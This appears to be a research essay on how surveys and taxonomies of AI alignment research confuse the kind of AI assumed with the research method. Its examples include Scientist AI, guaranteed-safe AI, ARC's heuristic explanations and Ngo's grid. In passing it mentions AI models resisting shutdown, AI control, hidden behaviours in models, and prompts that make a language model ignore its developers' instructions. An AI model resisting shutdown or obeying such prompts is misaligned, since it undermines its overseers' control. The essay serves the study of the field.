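They use a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why *R* might be tiny. To seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 mistakes.

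The theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent, and Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only to give a sense of scale. A single fault that made a Predictor underestimate every risk could produce all 10,000 mistakes. Bengio and colleagues argue that such broad faults would tend to change a Predictor's loss and so put it in a different group. But *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, so the bound is reassuring only if they are rare in that group too.

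Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors from different random starting points, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it, because a search could easily miss something that rare.

Another premise is that the Predictor will learn what is true and not just what people say. On most subjects, the training data would consist almost entirely of people's claims. The Explainer must therefore always include "*x* is true" among the possible explanations of why someone said *x*, which forces the Predictor to estimate how likely *x* is. Bengio and colleagues consider whether this works on subjects with few direct measurements an open empirical question. Researchers could study it by training a model on documents that repeat a popular mistake, along with measurements that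 count against it, and checking what probability the model assigns to the mistaken claim.

That experiment would need only an ordinary transformer trained on specially labelled data. The result would apply as much to current methods as to Scientist AI, so this part of the programme belongs partly under each answer. But the experiment would not test the safety argument, which also depends on restricting what training may reward.

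### Guaranteed-safe AI

Arb Research describes guaranteed-safe AI as an approach in which an AI system produces an output, such as a computer program, together with a guarantee that the output meets a formal safety specification. The guarantee depends on a world model, an explicit mathematical description of the environment the program will run in.

Suppose an AI writes a program to control the pump that fills a water tank, and the specification is that the water must stay below 10 metres. According to the world model, the pump raises the level by at most 0.2 metres a minute and nothing else raises it. The program checks the level every minute and runs the pump for the next minute only if the level is below 9.8 metres. If the water starts below 10 metres, it can never reach 10 metres. Anyone can verify this proof without knowing how the AI works or trusting its intentions. But if rain also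 falls into the tank, the tank may overflow even though the proof is valid, because the world model left out rain.

Supporters hope to use such proofs to get reliable work from AI systems they don't fully trust. They also imagine placing a gatekeeper between users and a dangerous system to let through only provably safe actions. People wouldn't need to find out what the AI believes, but they would have to make sure that the terms in the specification refer to the right things in the world.

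The AI that writes the program can be a current language model, because only the checking around it is new. These proofs are about what a network produces, whereas compact proofs are about the network's own accuracy. The guarantee therefore holds for any AI's output, however the AI was built.

Engineers already verify some programs and control systems in this way. Extending the method to advanced AI has been proposed but not demonstrated, and the weakest point of the proposal is the world model. A few equations describe a water tank well, but no one has comparable equations for how advice will affect the person who receives it. Experiments could show where a model's predictions fail, but not that the model had left nothing out. Scientist AI works within this limit by having the Predictor estimate the probability of harm. This makes it easier to apply to open-ended questions, but it cannot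 prove that a particular answer is safe.

### Brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes studies how the brain produces social and moral instincts, hoping that developers can adapt some of them for AGI. Arb Research quotes a description of the algorithm he has in mind as "a yet-to-be-invented variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". In existing systems of this type, an actor chooses what to do, a critic predicts how much reward will follow, and a model predicts the consequences of each action.

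His programme starts from the idea that particular innate circuits are partly responsible for these instincts. If researchers knew what the circuits respond to, they might be able to give an AI a similar reward. They would also need to know how a reward system and a set of experiences together lead to particular values.

People provide some evidence on this, since they are capable learners who usually come to care about others. The test system is the brain, and the measurements come from neuroscience. Unlike in most work on new designs, researchers can already study something that resembles the assumed AI.

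The step from brains to machines still depends on argument. An AI might have the same reward circuits but no body or childhood, and far more power than the people around it. People with similar circuits also grow up with very different values, so copying the reward might not be enough. Researchers could test a proposed social reward in today's reinforcement learning systems, but a failure would be hard to interpret, because the reward might be wrong or might work only with a learning algorithm that nobody has invented yet.

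### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy also thinks current methods are not enough, but her programme is mathematical. She wants a theory of intelligent agents that covers both people and the AI they would want, and that defines what it means for two agents to be aligned. Developers would then use this theory to derive formal requirements for a training process.

As part of this work, Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel. MIRI describes it as a framework for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true one. This is the normal situation for an agent smaller than the world it lives in.

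Suppose every second symbol in a long sequence is 0, and the others follow a rule too complicated for the agent to represent. A standard Bayesian agent considers only hypotheses that give probabilities for every symbol, and all of these are wrong. The usual guarantees that it will learn to predict well therefore don't apply, even for the easy symbols. An infra-Bayesian agent can also use the partial hypothesis that every second symbol is 0 and the rest could be anything. It then chooses the action with the best worst-case result among the possibilities this hypothesis allows.

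Kosoy doesn't need to build such an agent to prove what it will learn. Her agenda therefore fits the usual pairing, and "foundational" is accurate whether it describes the kind of AI she assumes or her method. If the theory eventually leads to a particular training process, engineers could build and test it, but the existing theorems don't depend on that.

### Why so few people test new designs

Researchers can download an existing language model and start experimenting, but they must build a new design before they can study it, and often must first invent a missing part. LawZero has no finished method for labelling its data, and Byrnes's learning algorithm doesn't exist. Researchers can't yet experiment on either complete system, so they test components, use stand-ins or return to theory.

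An early prototype of a new design will probably be much less capable than the best existing models, and weak systems are often easy to understand and control. If a small program built on new foundations were transparent, researchers would need to know whether this was because of its foundations or its size. They could compare it with a neural network of similar ability, then repeat the comparison as both became more capable. But repeating the comparison requires a design that can be scaled up, which MIRI's programme never publicly produced.

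Current methods also have an advantage in time and money. MIRI gave up its main effort partly because it was racing against AI that others were building with current methods. Even a successful alternative would have to become useful enough for developers to adopt before that race ended.

Outsiders may underestimate how much of this research has taken place, because people who believe a new design could make AI more capable are the most likely to keep it secret. Secrecy also makes failures less useful. MIRI spent years learning that its approach wasn't working well enough, but a group starting on new foundations today can't examine MIRI's code to see which ideas it tried.

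## What the confusion does to maps of the field

Newcomers and funders often start from a field map, meaning a survey, taxonomy or list that sorts alignment research into categories. A map can mislead them if a heading describes the method of the research and they take it to describe the kind of AI, or the other way round. They may then miss published research they want because it appears under a heading where they wouldn't look.

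### Clusters found by a computer

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) used a computer to look for divisions in the field because researchers had no agreed way to divide it up. The team gathered papers, blog posts, books and interviews, then concentrated on 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, and 707 papers from a preprint server.

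1. They joined each paper's title to its abstract. Forum posts often have no abstract, so they used the first two to five paragraphs instead.
2. A language model called SPECTER turned each text into a list of 768 numbers, giving similar lists to similar texts.
3. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorted the lists into five groups, so that each article was closer to the centre of its own group than to any other centre.
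4. The researchers named each group after looking at who had written the most articles in it, then checked the names against the group's most common words.

| Cluster | Articles | Subject | Kirchner and colleagues' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | AI that acts in an environment, usually after reinforcement learning | Applied |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal and conceptual foundations for alignment research | Theoretical |
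| Tool alignment | 593 | AI that turns an input into an output, such as a language model | Applied |
| AI governance | 383 | How humanity can best manage the arrival of advanced AI | Theoretical |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning what people want and stopping AI from acting against it | Theoretical |

(The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, somewhat more than the 2,845 articles in the two sources.)

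"Agent alignment" and "tool alignment" refer to kinds of AI, while "alignment foundations" refers to a kind of work. The most prolific writers in the foundations cluster included Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, the MIRI researchers who wrote *Embedded Agency*, and the cluster is labelled "agent foundations" in an appendix. But Kirchner and colleagues defined it as finding foundations for "current and future" alignment research, which doesn't specify a kind of AI. A theorem about reinforcement learning could reasonably go in either of the first two clusters.

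The last column is the weakest part of the map. SPECTER compared the wording of articles, not their methods, and the paper warns that similarly worded articles may use different methods. Yet it describes three clusters, totalling 2,041 articles, as theoretical. Paul Christiano was among the five most prolific writers in both an "applied" cluster and a "theoretical" one, although much of his writing in those years was conceptual argument. The clusters may also partly reflect where people published, since an abstract is worded differently from the opening of a blog post. The "theoretical" articles came mostly from the forum and the "applied" ones mostly from the preprint server.

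### Two maps made by hand

Arb Research sorted about 800 links for its 2025 review, up from about 300 the year before. Its team tried automatic clustering but was unimpressed by the results. Instead, they drew up a tree of roughly 70 research agendas and spent about two hours on each. An agenda could be held together by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators".

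The tree's main branches sort agendas by several criteria at once. "Black-box safety" and "white-box safety" differ in whether researchers look inside the model. "Make AI solve it" describes who does the work, "multi-agent first" describes a subject, and "theory" describes a method. As a result, readers can't tell from the branch alone what kind of AI an agenda assumes. The scheme is still sensible for looking things up, and Arb Research itself calls the review shallow and one of its branches conceptually unclean.

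A postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI published another hand-made map in 2025. It has eight broad areas and doesn't separate theoretical from empirical work, because many topics include both. This mostly avoids the problem. Debate, for example, stays in one place whether researchers prove theorems about it or have language models argue with each other.

One of the eight areas, "Formal Methods & Structured Reasoning", partly brings the problem back. It groups agent foundations with formal verification and neuro-symbolic integration. Formal verification, as the map describes it, means proving that a model is safe, which could be one that already exists. Neuro-symbolic integration combines neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules, which may amount to a new design. Agent foundations studies how any intelligent agent should make decisions. So this one area covers all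 three answers to the question of which AI the research assumes.

Readers can't infer the method from the word "formal" either. Engineers can build and test a neuro-symbolic system, which contains formal rules, without proving anything about it. The map lists corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction or shutdown, under "Alignment". That separates the shutdown problem from agent foundations, although MIRI's researchers worked on both. The postdoc acknowledged that the categories overlap and that the map favours familiar areas.

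### A recount of the theory branch

The *Theory* page of Arb Research's Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists nine agendas, with 65 papers and posts between them. As a small test, the table below classifies each agenda by the kind of AI it assumes and by its main method, using the review's descriptions and lists of outputs.

| Agenda | Outputs | Assumed AI | Reason | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
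| Agent foundations | 10 | Any agent | Results should hold whatever an agent is made of | Proof and argument |
| Tiling agents | 4 | Any agent | Any system that modifies itself might lose its goals | Proof and argument |
| High-actuation spaces | 7 | Any agent | The description of goals should work on any hardware | Argument |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 4 | Current methods | The proofs are about training neural networks with human data | Proof |
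| Heuristic explanations | 5 | Current methods | The aim is to predict extreme behaviour in neural networks | Proof and calculation |
| Behaviour alignment theory | 10 | Any agent | The models describe powerful agents in general | Proof |
| Other corrigibility | 9 | Current methods | The researchers expect AGI to come from something like today's training | Argument |
| Natural abstractions | 10 | Any agent | The question is which concepts different minds share | Proof and argument |
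| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | Any agent | The theory covers both people and AI | Proof |

Six of the nine agendas are about agents in general, and three are about AI built by current methods. Those three account for 18 of the 65 outputs, or 28 percent. None of the nine assumes a specified new design, because Arb Research puts Scientist AI and brain-like AI in a different branch, "safety by construction".

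"Theory" describes the method accurately, since none of the nine relies mainly on experiments, but it is a poor guide to what kind of AI the work assumes. ARC's work, listed as "heuristic explanations", is in the same branch as agent foundations even though it is about the networks that companies train today. Arb Research describes the whole branch as an attempt to understand "current and future AI systems", so a reader who took "theory" to mean agents in general would be adding a claim that isn't in the map.

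Five of the codings are open to dispute:

- High-actuation spaces starts from the worry that later AI may run on very different hardware, such as chips modelled on the brain. Someone could therefore say that it assumes a new design.
- The learning-theoretic agenda is meant to lead to requirements for a new training process, so it could also count as a new design.
- Behaviour alignment theory is mixed. It includes Thornley's proposal for agents with no preference between lifespans, which is general, but also *A Safety Case for a Deployed LLM*, which is about language models.
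- Some asymptotic guarantees might hold for any learner that has good enough data and enough time, not only for neural networks.
- Other corrigibility includes essays about goals in general as well as cryptographic work on removing hidden behaviours from machine learning models.

Between one and four of the nine agendas are about current methods, depending on how these disputes are resolved. Only heuristic explanations qualifies on every reasonable reading. The exact count matters less than the fact that readers can't work it out from the heading.

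### Mathematics in other branches

A reader who wants mathematics about current networks will also miss a lot by reading only the theory branch. Arb Research's white-box branch includes singular learning theory, under "learning dynamics and developmental interpretability", and belief-state geometry, under "representation structure and geometry". This placement is reasonable because both programmes study the inside of networks, but ARC does that too.

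The review has many cross-references, but the "see also" line for heuristic explanations lists neither of the other two entries, and their lines don't list heuristic explanations. The line for representation geometry does list natural abstractions, which is about minds in general.

Other branches of the tree also contain mathematics. The agenda on reinforcement learning safety, which includes provable methods for inferring what people want from their behavior, is under "black-box safety". A paper with proofs about debate is under "make AI solve it". The dataset of Newcomb-like questions by Oesterheld and colleagues tests language models on a classic topic of agent foundations, and it is listed under "tools for aligning multiple AIs".

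Other maps divide the field differently. In its Alignment Project, the UK's AI Security Institute made the mathematics of training a separate research area. Its *Learning Theory* page covers how training shapes what a system does in new situations, and it treats failures of learning as one way alignment can fail. A mathematician who started there would find singular learning theory's central question immediately, without having to think of it as interpretability.

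### Misjudging how neglected a topic is

Arb Research estimates how many people work on most agendas, in full-time equivalents. The ranges are wide and some people may be counted under more than one agenda, so only large differences are informative.

Suppose a funder wants to know how many people do mathematics about current neural networks, and looks only under "theory". The funder would count an estimated 1 to 10 people working on heuristic explanations and 5 to 10 on asymptotic guarantees, or 6 to 20 in total. This leaves out the two interpretability agendas, which have 10 to 50 people each. Much of their work is experimental, so including everyone in them would give too high a total, 26 to 120. Even if only a fifth of those people did mathematics, the total would be 10 to 40, nearly twice the funder's figure.

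The opposite mistake is to treat everyone in the theory branch as working on agents in general. Apart from the agent foundations entry, the branch's eight agendas have 14 to 73 people in total. The three on current methods account for 7 to 30, which leaves 7 to 43 working on agents in general. The funder would think this research had almost twice as many people as it does, and might give it less money.

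These errors are possible but have not been observed. People do use the review as a guide to the field. In 2026, one forum user recommended its agent foundations entry as a decent starting point, but warned that it was a few months out of date and perhaps too coarse. Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the safety community undervalues ARC's kind of work. But he didn't blame the way people classify it, and there are other explanations, such as doubts about whether the mathematics will be ready in time. He also expected ARC to grow quickly over the following months, so any estimate of its size will soon be out of date.

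### Misjudging what will last

Some theoretical work would lose its use if another kind of AI replaced neural networks. ARC's plan is tied to how neural networks are trained, and so are asymptotic guarantees, which describe what happens as the quality of the human data, the training time and the capacity of the network increase. The proofs would still be valid, but they would be irrelevant to a machine that learned in another way. Someone who thinks that theory is always about agents in general may miss this and expect all of it to stay useful.

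Work on high-actuation spaces, in the same branch, responds to this danger. The researchers point out that most interpretability tools assume that models do linear algebra on graphics chips. They think methods for reading or steering a model's internal activity would fail on a system that computes differently enough, so they want to describe a system's goals without reference to what it runs on. Their success is far from certain, but their work might survive a change that would make ARC's plan irrelevant.

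Experiments on today's models can also have lasting value. A particular model's score on the Newcomb-like questions will lose its interest when people stop using that model, but researchers can put the same questions to any later system that can read, whatever its design, and compare the answers.

Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) gives adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, as an example of a subject that has outlived its first experiments. The typical attack used to be an altered picture that an image classifier got wrong. Now it is often a prompt that gets a language model to ignore its developers' instructions, and Ngo expects future attacks to make models actively try to cause harm. The question of how inputs can make a model fail is still important, though many of the old results no longer are.

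### Judging research by the wrong standard

The theory branch contains work that readers should check in different ways. "Other corrigibility" is mostly arguments about what training will produce. Readers who expect theorems may dismiss it for lacking them, or trust it as if it had them. The second mistake is worse if Carlsmith is right that people have a poor record of judging conceptual work.

Even a single agenda can need more than one standard. Under behaviour alignment theory, a reader can examine the assumptions behind Thornley's theorems one by one to judge how useful the theorems are, but a safety case for a deployed language model is a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use, so the reader would also have to consider what it leaves out. Arb Research's list of agent foundations outputs includes Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*,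 so at least one person in the field thinks neither of the usual standards fits.

Something similar can happen to research outside the theory branch. Because singular learning theory appears under interpretability, a reader may judge it entirely by its experiments on transformers and never learn that Watanabe proved its main results. A reader who meets it as theory may accept the theorems without asking whether they apply to ordinary training. Ji and colleagues' experiment on Pythia-1B raises doubts that would matter a great deal to this second reader.

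The forum commenter who objected that "theoretical agent-foundations work" lacks reliable feedback made this kind of error, judging a subject by the weakness of one method. The commenter was not, however, a reader of these maps.

### Adding separate tags

The simplest remedy is to keep the tree and give each entry two more labels, one for the kind of AI it assumes and one for its method. Readers could then filter entries by either label across all branches.

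Arb Research has already done most of the groundwork for sorting agendas by the kind of AI they assume. It publishes its data and tags agendas by general approach, target case and the problems they address. No tag records the assumed AI, but the text often includes it. For example, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* page on steering includes the premise that language models "might scale to AGI". A reader can identify the assumed AI from that page, but can't use the website to list every other agenda that shares the assumption.

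At five minutes per entry, labelling 70 agendas would take about six hours, and labelling 800 links would take about 67. Disagreement over labels is a bigger problem than the time. Five of the nine agendas in the recount could reasonably have received a different label, and a single tag would hide this. Two people could label the entries independently and publish the cases where they differ. Labelling papers instead of agendas would also help, because a mixed agenda such as behaviour alignment theory often contains papers that are easy to classify.

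Authors could save mapmakers much of this guesswork by stating what kind of AI they assume. Google DeepMind did so in its plan for AGI safety. Samuel Albanie, who co-wrote the plan, discusses its assumptions one at a time in Filan (2025), *45*, an episode of the AXRP podcast. One is "current paradigm continuation", which means that developers will keep building AI in broadly the same way as now. Another is that AI's abilities need not stop at the human level. Neither implies anything about whether the supporting research should consist of experiments, proofs or arguments.

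An easier alternative is to list the same work in several places. Arb Research already allows this, and a safety case based on debate appears under both "debate" and "asymptotic guarantees". Listing ARC's work under interpretability too would help the mathematician who looks there first. But repeated entries make the work harder to count, and a reader who finds one entry still doesn't learn which kind of AI the work assumes. According to the *Methodology* page of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, the team may later move from a tree to a richer structure.

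### Ngo's grid

The approach and target-case tags come from Ngo's essay, which addresses a confusion much like the one about "prosaic". Alignment and capability are primarily properties of AI systems, but people also use the terms to classify research. Training language models on human feedback, for instance, makes them both more obedient and more capable, so it is hard to classify that work as only "alignment research" or only "capabilities research". Ngo therefore proposed sorting research by how it is done and by which failures it is meant to prevent.

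| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | Training on human feedback | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Studying training algorithms | Helping people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge (scalable oversight) | Preventing harm from AI that may be misaligned (AI control) |
| Cognitivist science | Finding individual concepts inside a network | Working out a network's algorithms (mechanistic interpretability) | Agent foundations |

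Engineers mainly try to make something work. Behaviourist scientists study what a system does, and cognitivist scientists study how it thinks. Ngo defined alignment research as whatever lies near the bottom right corner of his map and capabilities research as whatever lies near the top left, with a spectrum in between. He called the exact placement of each field "inherently subjective".

Unlike the usual two camps, the grid puts agent foundations in the same row as mechanistic interpretability, because both try to understand thinking and not just behaviour. This is an advantage, because a reader can't mistake the row for a kind of AI. But the grid doesn't record the kind of AI anywhere else, and its rows don't correspond to experiment, proof and argument either. Arb Research added a fourth approach, "maths/philosophy", for work that supplies concepts to the others. This groups mathematics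 with argument, as Bensinger's "whiteboards" did.

Four of Arb Research's agendas show what the tags leave out. All four have exactly the same pair, "cognitivist science" and "worst-case".

| Agenda | Branch of the review | Assumed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | Theory | Any agent |
| Causal abstractions | White-box safety | Current methods |
| Learning dynamics | White-box safety | Current methods |
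| Brain-like AGI safety | Safety by construction | A specified new design |

Together, the four agendas cover every answer to the question of which AI they assume. They also differ in method, from proofs about self-modifying agents to experiments on transformers. Someone who filtered the review by Ngo's two tags would get all four and have to read each entry to tell them apart.

A later review of Ngo's essay suggested more dimensions, such as whether research makes precise or vague statements and whether it deals with the human side of alignment as well as the AI side. The reviewer also objected, as "a relatively minor quibble", that Ngo put too much emphasis on understanding deep learning, since a different route to AI might be better. This objection is about what kind of AI the research assumes. If the grid had a third dimension for that assumption, it could have shown their disagreement.

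### Putting a date on "prosaic"

The half-joking proposal to write "2025 prosaic AI" would solve a different problem, that labels such as "current methods" go out of date. Adding a year is easy, and Arb Research's review in effect already has one because it covers work from December 2024 to November 2025.

But adding a year to the label doesn't specify which techniques it covers. Arb Research notes that ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, was studying diffusion language models in 2025. These models refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it one word at a time. Diffusion models and ordinary chatbots would both count as 2025 prosaic AI, yet a result about predicting the next word might hold only for the chatbots. Where such differences matter, the label has to include the technique as well.

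Adding a date, as in "2025 prosaic AI", also doesn't prevent readers from taking "prosaic" in its everyday sense. The LessWrong page *Agent Foundations*, last edited in September 2026, contrasts working out "fundamental confusions" about agents with "more prosaic approaches", which a newcomer could easily take to mean more practical ones. Arb Research itself uses the everyday sense when it complains that some Chinese companies neglect safety even in "the prosaic safeguards sense". The phrase "methods current in 2025" is longer but leaves less room for misunderstanding.

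### Sorting by problem

Funders often care more about solving a problem than about the kind of research that solves it, so a map could sort research by problem. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* page does this, using a list of problems that the researcher known as davidad published in 2023. The page links 24 agendas to the problem that human values are hard to specify and that small errors could be catastrophic, and six to the problem that an agent pursuing a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or modification.

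The six show the value and the limits of this approach. Four come from the theory branch: agent foundations, tiling agents, behaviour alignment theory and other corrigibility. They include work on agents in general and work that expects something like today's training, so a funder can compare the two kinds whatever their label. The other two come from the multi-agent branch, where few people interested in shutdown would look.

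But the agenda that covers tests of whether current models resist shutdown isn't among the six. Arb Research put it under "other evals", a miscellaneous category that also includes tests of honesty and flattery. A funder who relied on the index would find the theoretical work on shutdown but miss the experiments. Better tagging could fix this particular gap.

Disagreement about what the problems are would be harder to fix. Arb Research calls the list "noncanonical" and explains that each problem belongs to one view of the field. Researchers who reject that view may think a problem on the list isn't real, or that the list leaves out the most important one. Sorting by problem also doesn't show which AI a proposed solution would work for, and a funder would need to know that before paying for it.

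### Finer concepts of alignment

A paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning traces some of these disagreements to the word "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, suggest asking what people are trying to align, and to what. They distinguish three common ideals:

- Task reliability means that an AI does what its developers or users want it to do.
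- Social judiciousness means that AI doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society.
- Takeover avoidance means that highly capable AI doesn't pursue goals that are bad for people.

These ideals can conflict. A language model that makes up fewer facts is more reliable and spreads less misinformation. But someone worried about takeover may see a more competent model as more dangerous, unless other safeguards improve at the same time. A map that lists work on reducing made-up facts as "alignment", with no note of which ideal the work serves, would therefore hide a dispute about whether the work is good.

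Jha and colleagues ask researchers to use more specific concepts, acknowledge disagreements about method openly, and distinguish the ideal of alignment from the stand-ins they measure in experiments. The last request is similar to recording the test system separately from the assumed AI. Both are meant to keep readers from mistaking a measurement on today's models for a result about something else.

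However, their three ideals can't replace the other two labels. ARC's mathematicians and the researchers who study tiling agents both want to avoid a takeover, but they make different assumptions about AI. Adding the ideal as a third label would make the map more informative but slower to produce. The third label is probably most useful in a map of all machine learning, since nearly every entry in a map of catastrophic risk research would have the same ideal.

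Jha and colleagues also want conferences to choose reviewers according to the ideal a paper serves. This would help with papers whose importance depends on that ideal. But a reviewer who worries about takeover may be unable to follow a proof or spot a badly designed experiment, so conferences would also have to match reviewers to the paper's method to ensure that someone could check the evidence.

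Their paper also gives "prosaic" another meaning. "The prosaic view of capable AI" is their name for the view that intelligence is simply the ability to carry out tasks well. That is a claim about what intelligence is, and someone could hold it about AI of any design.
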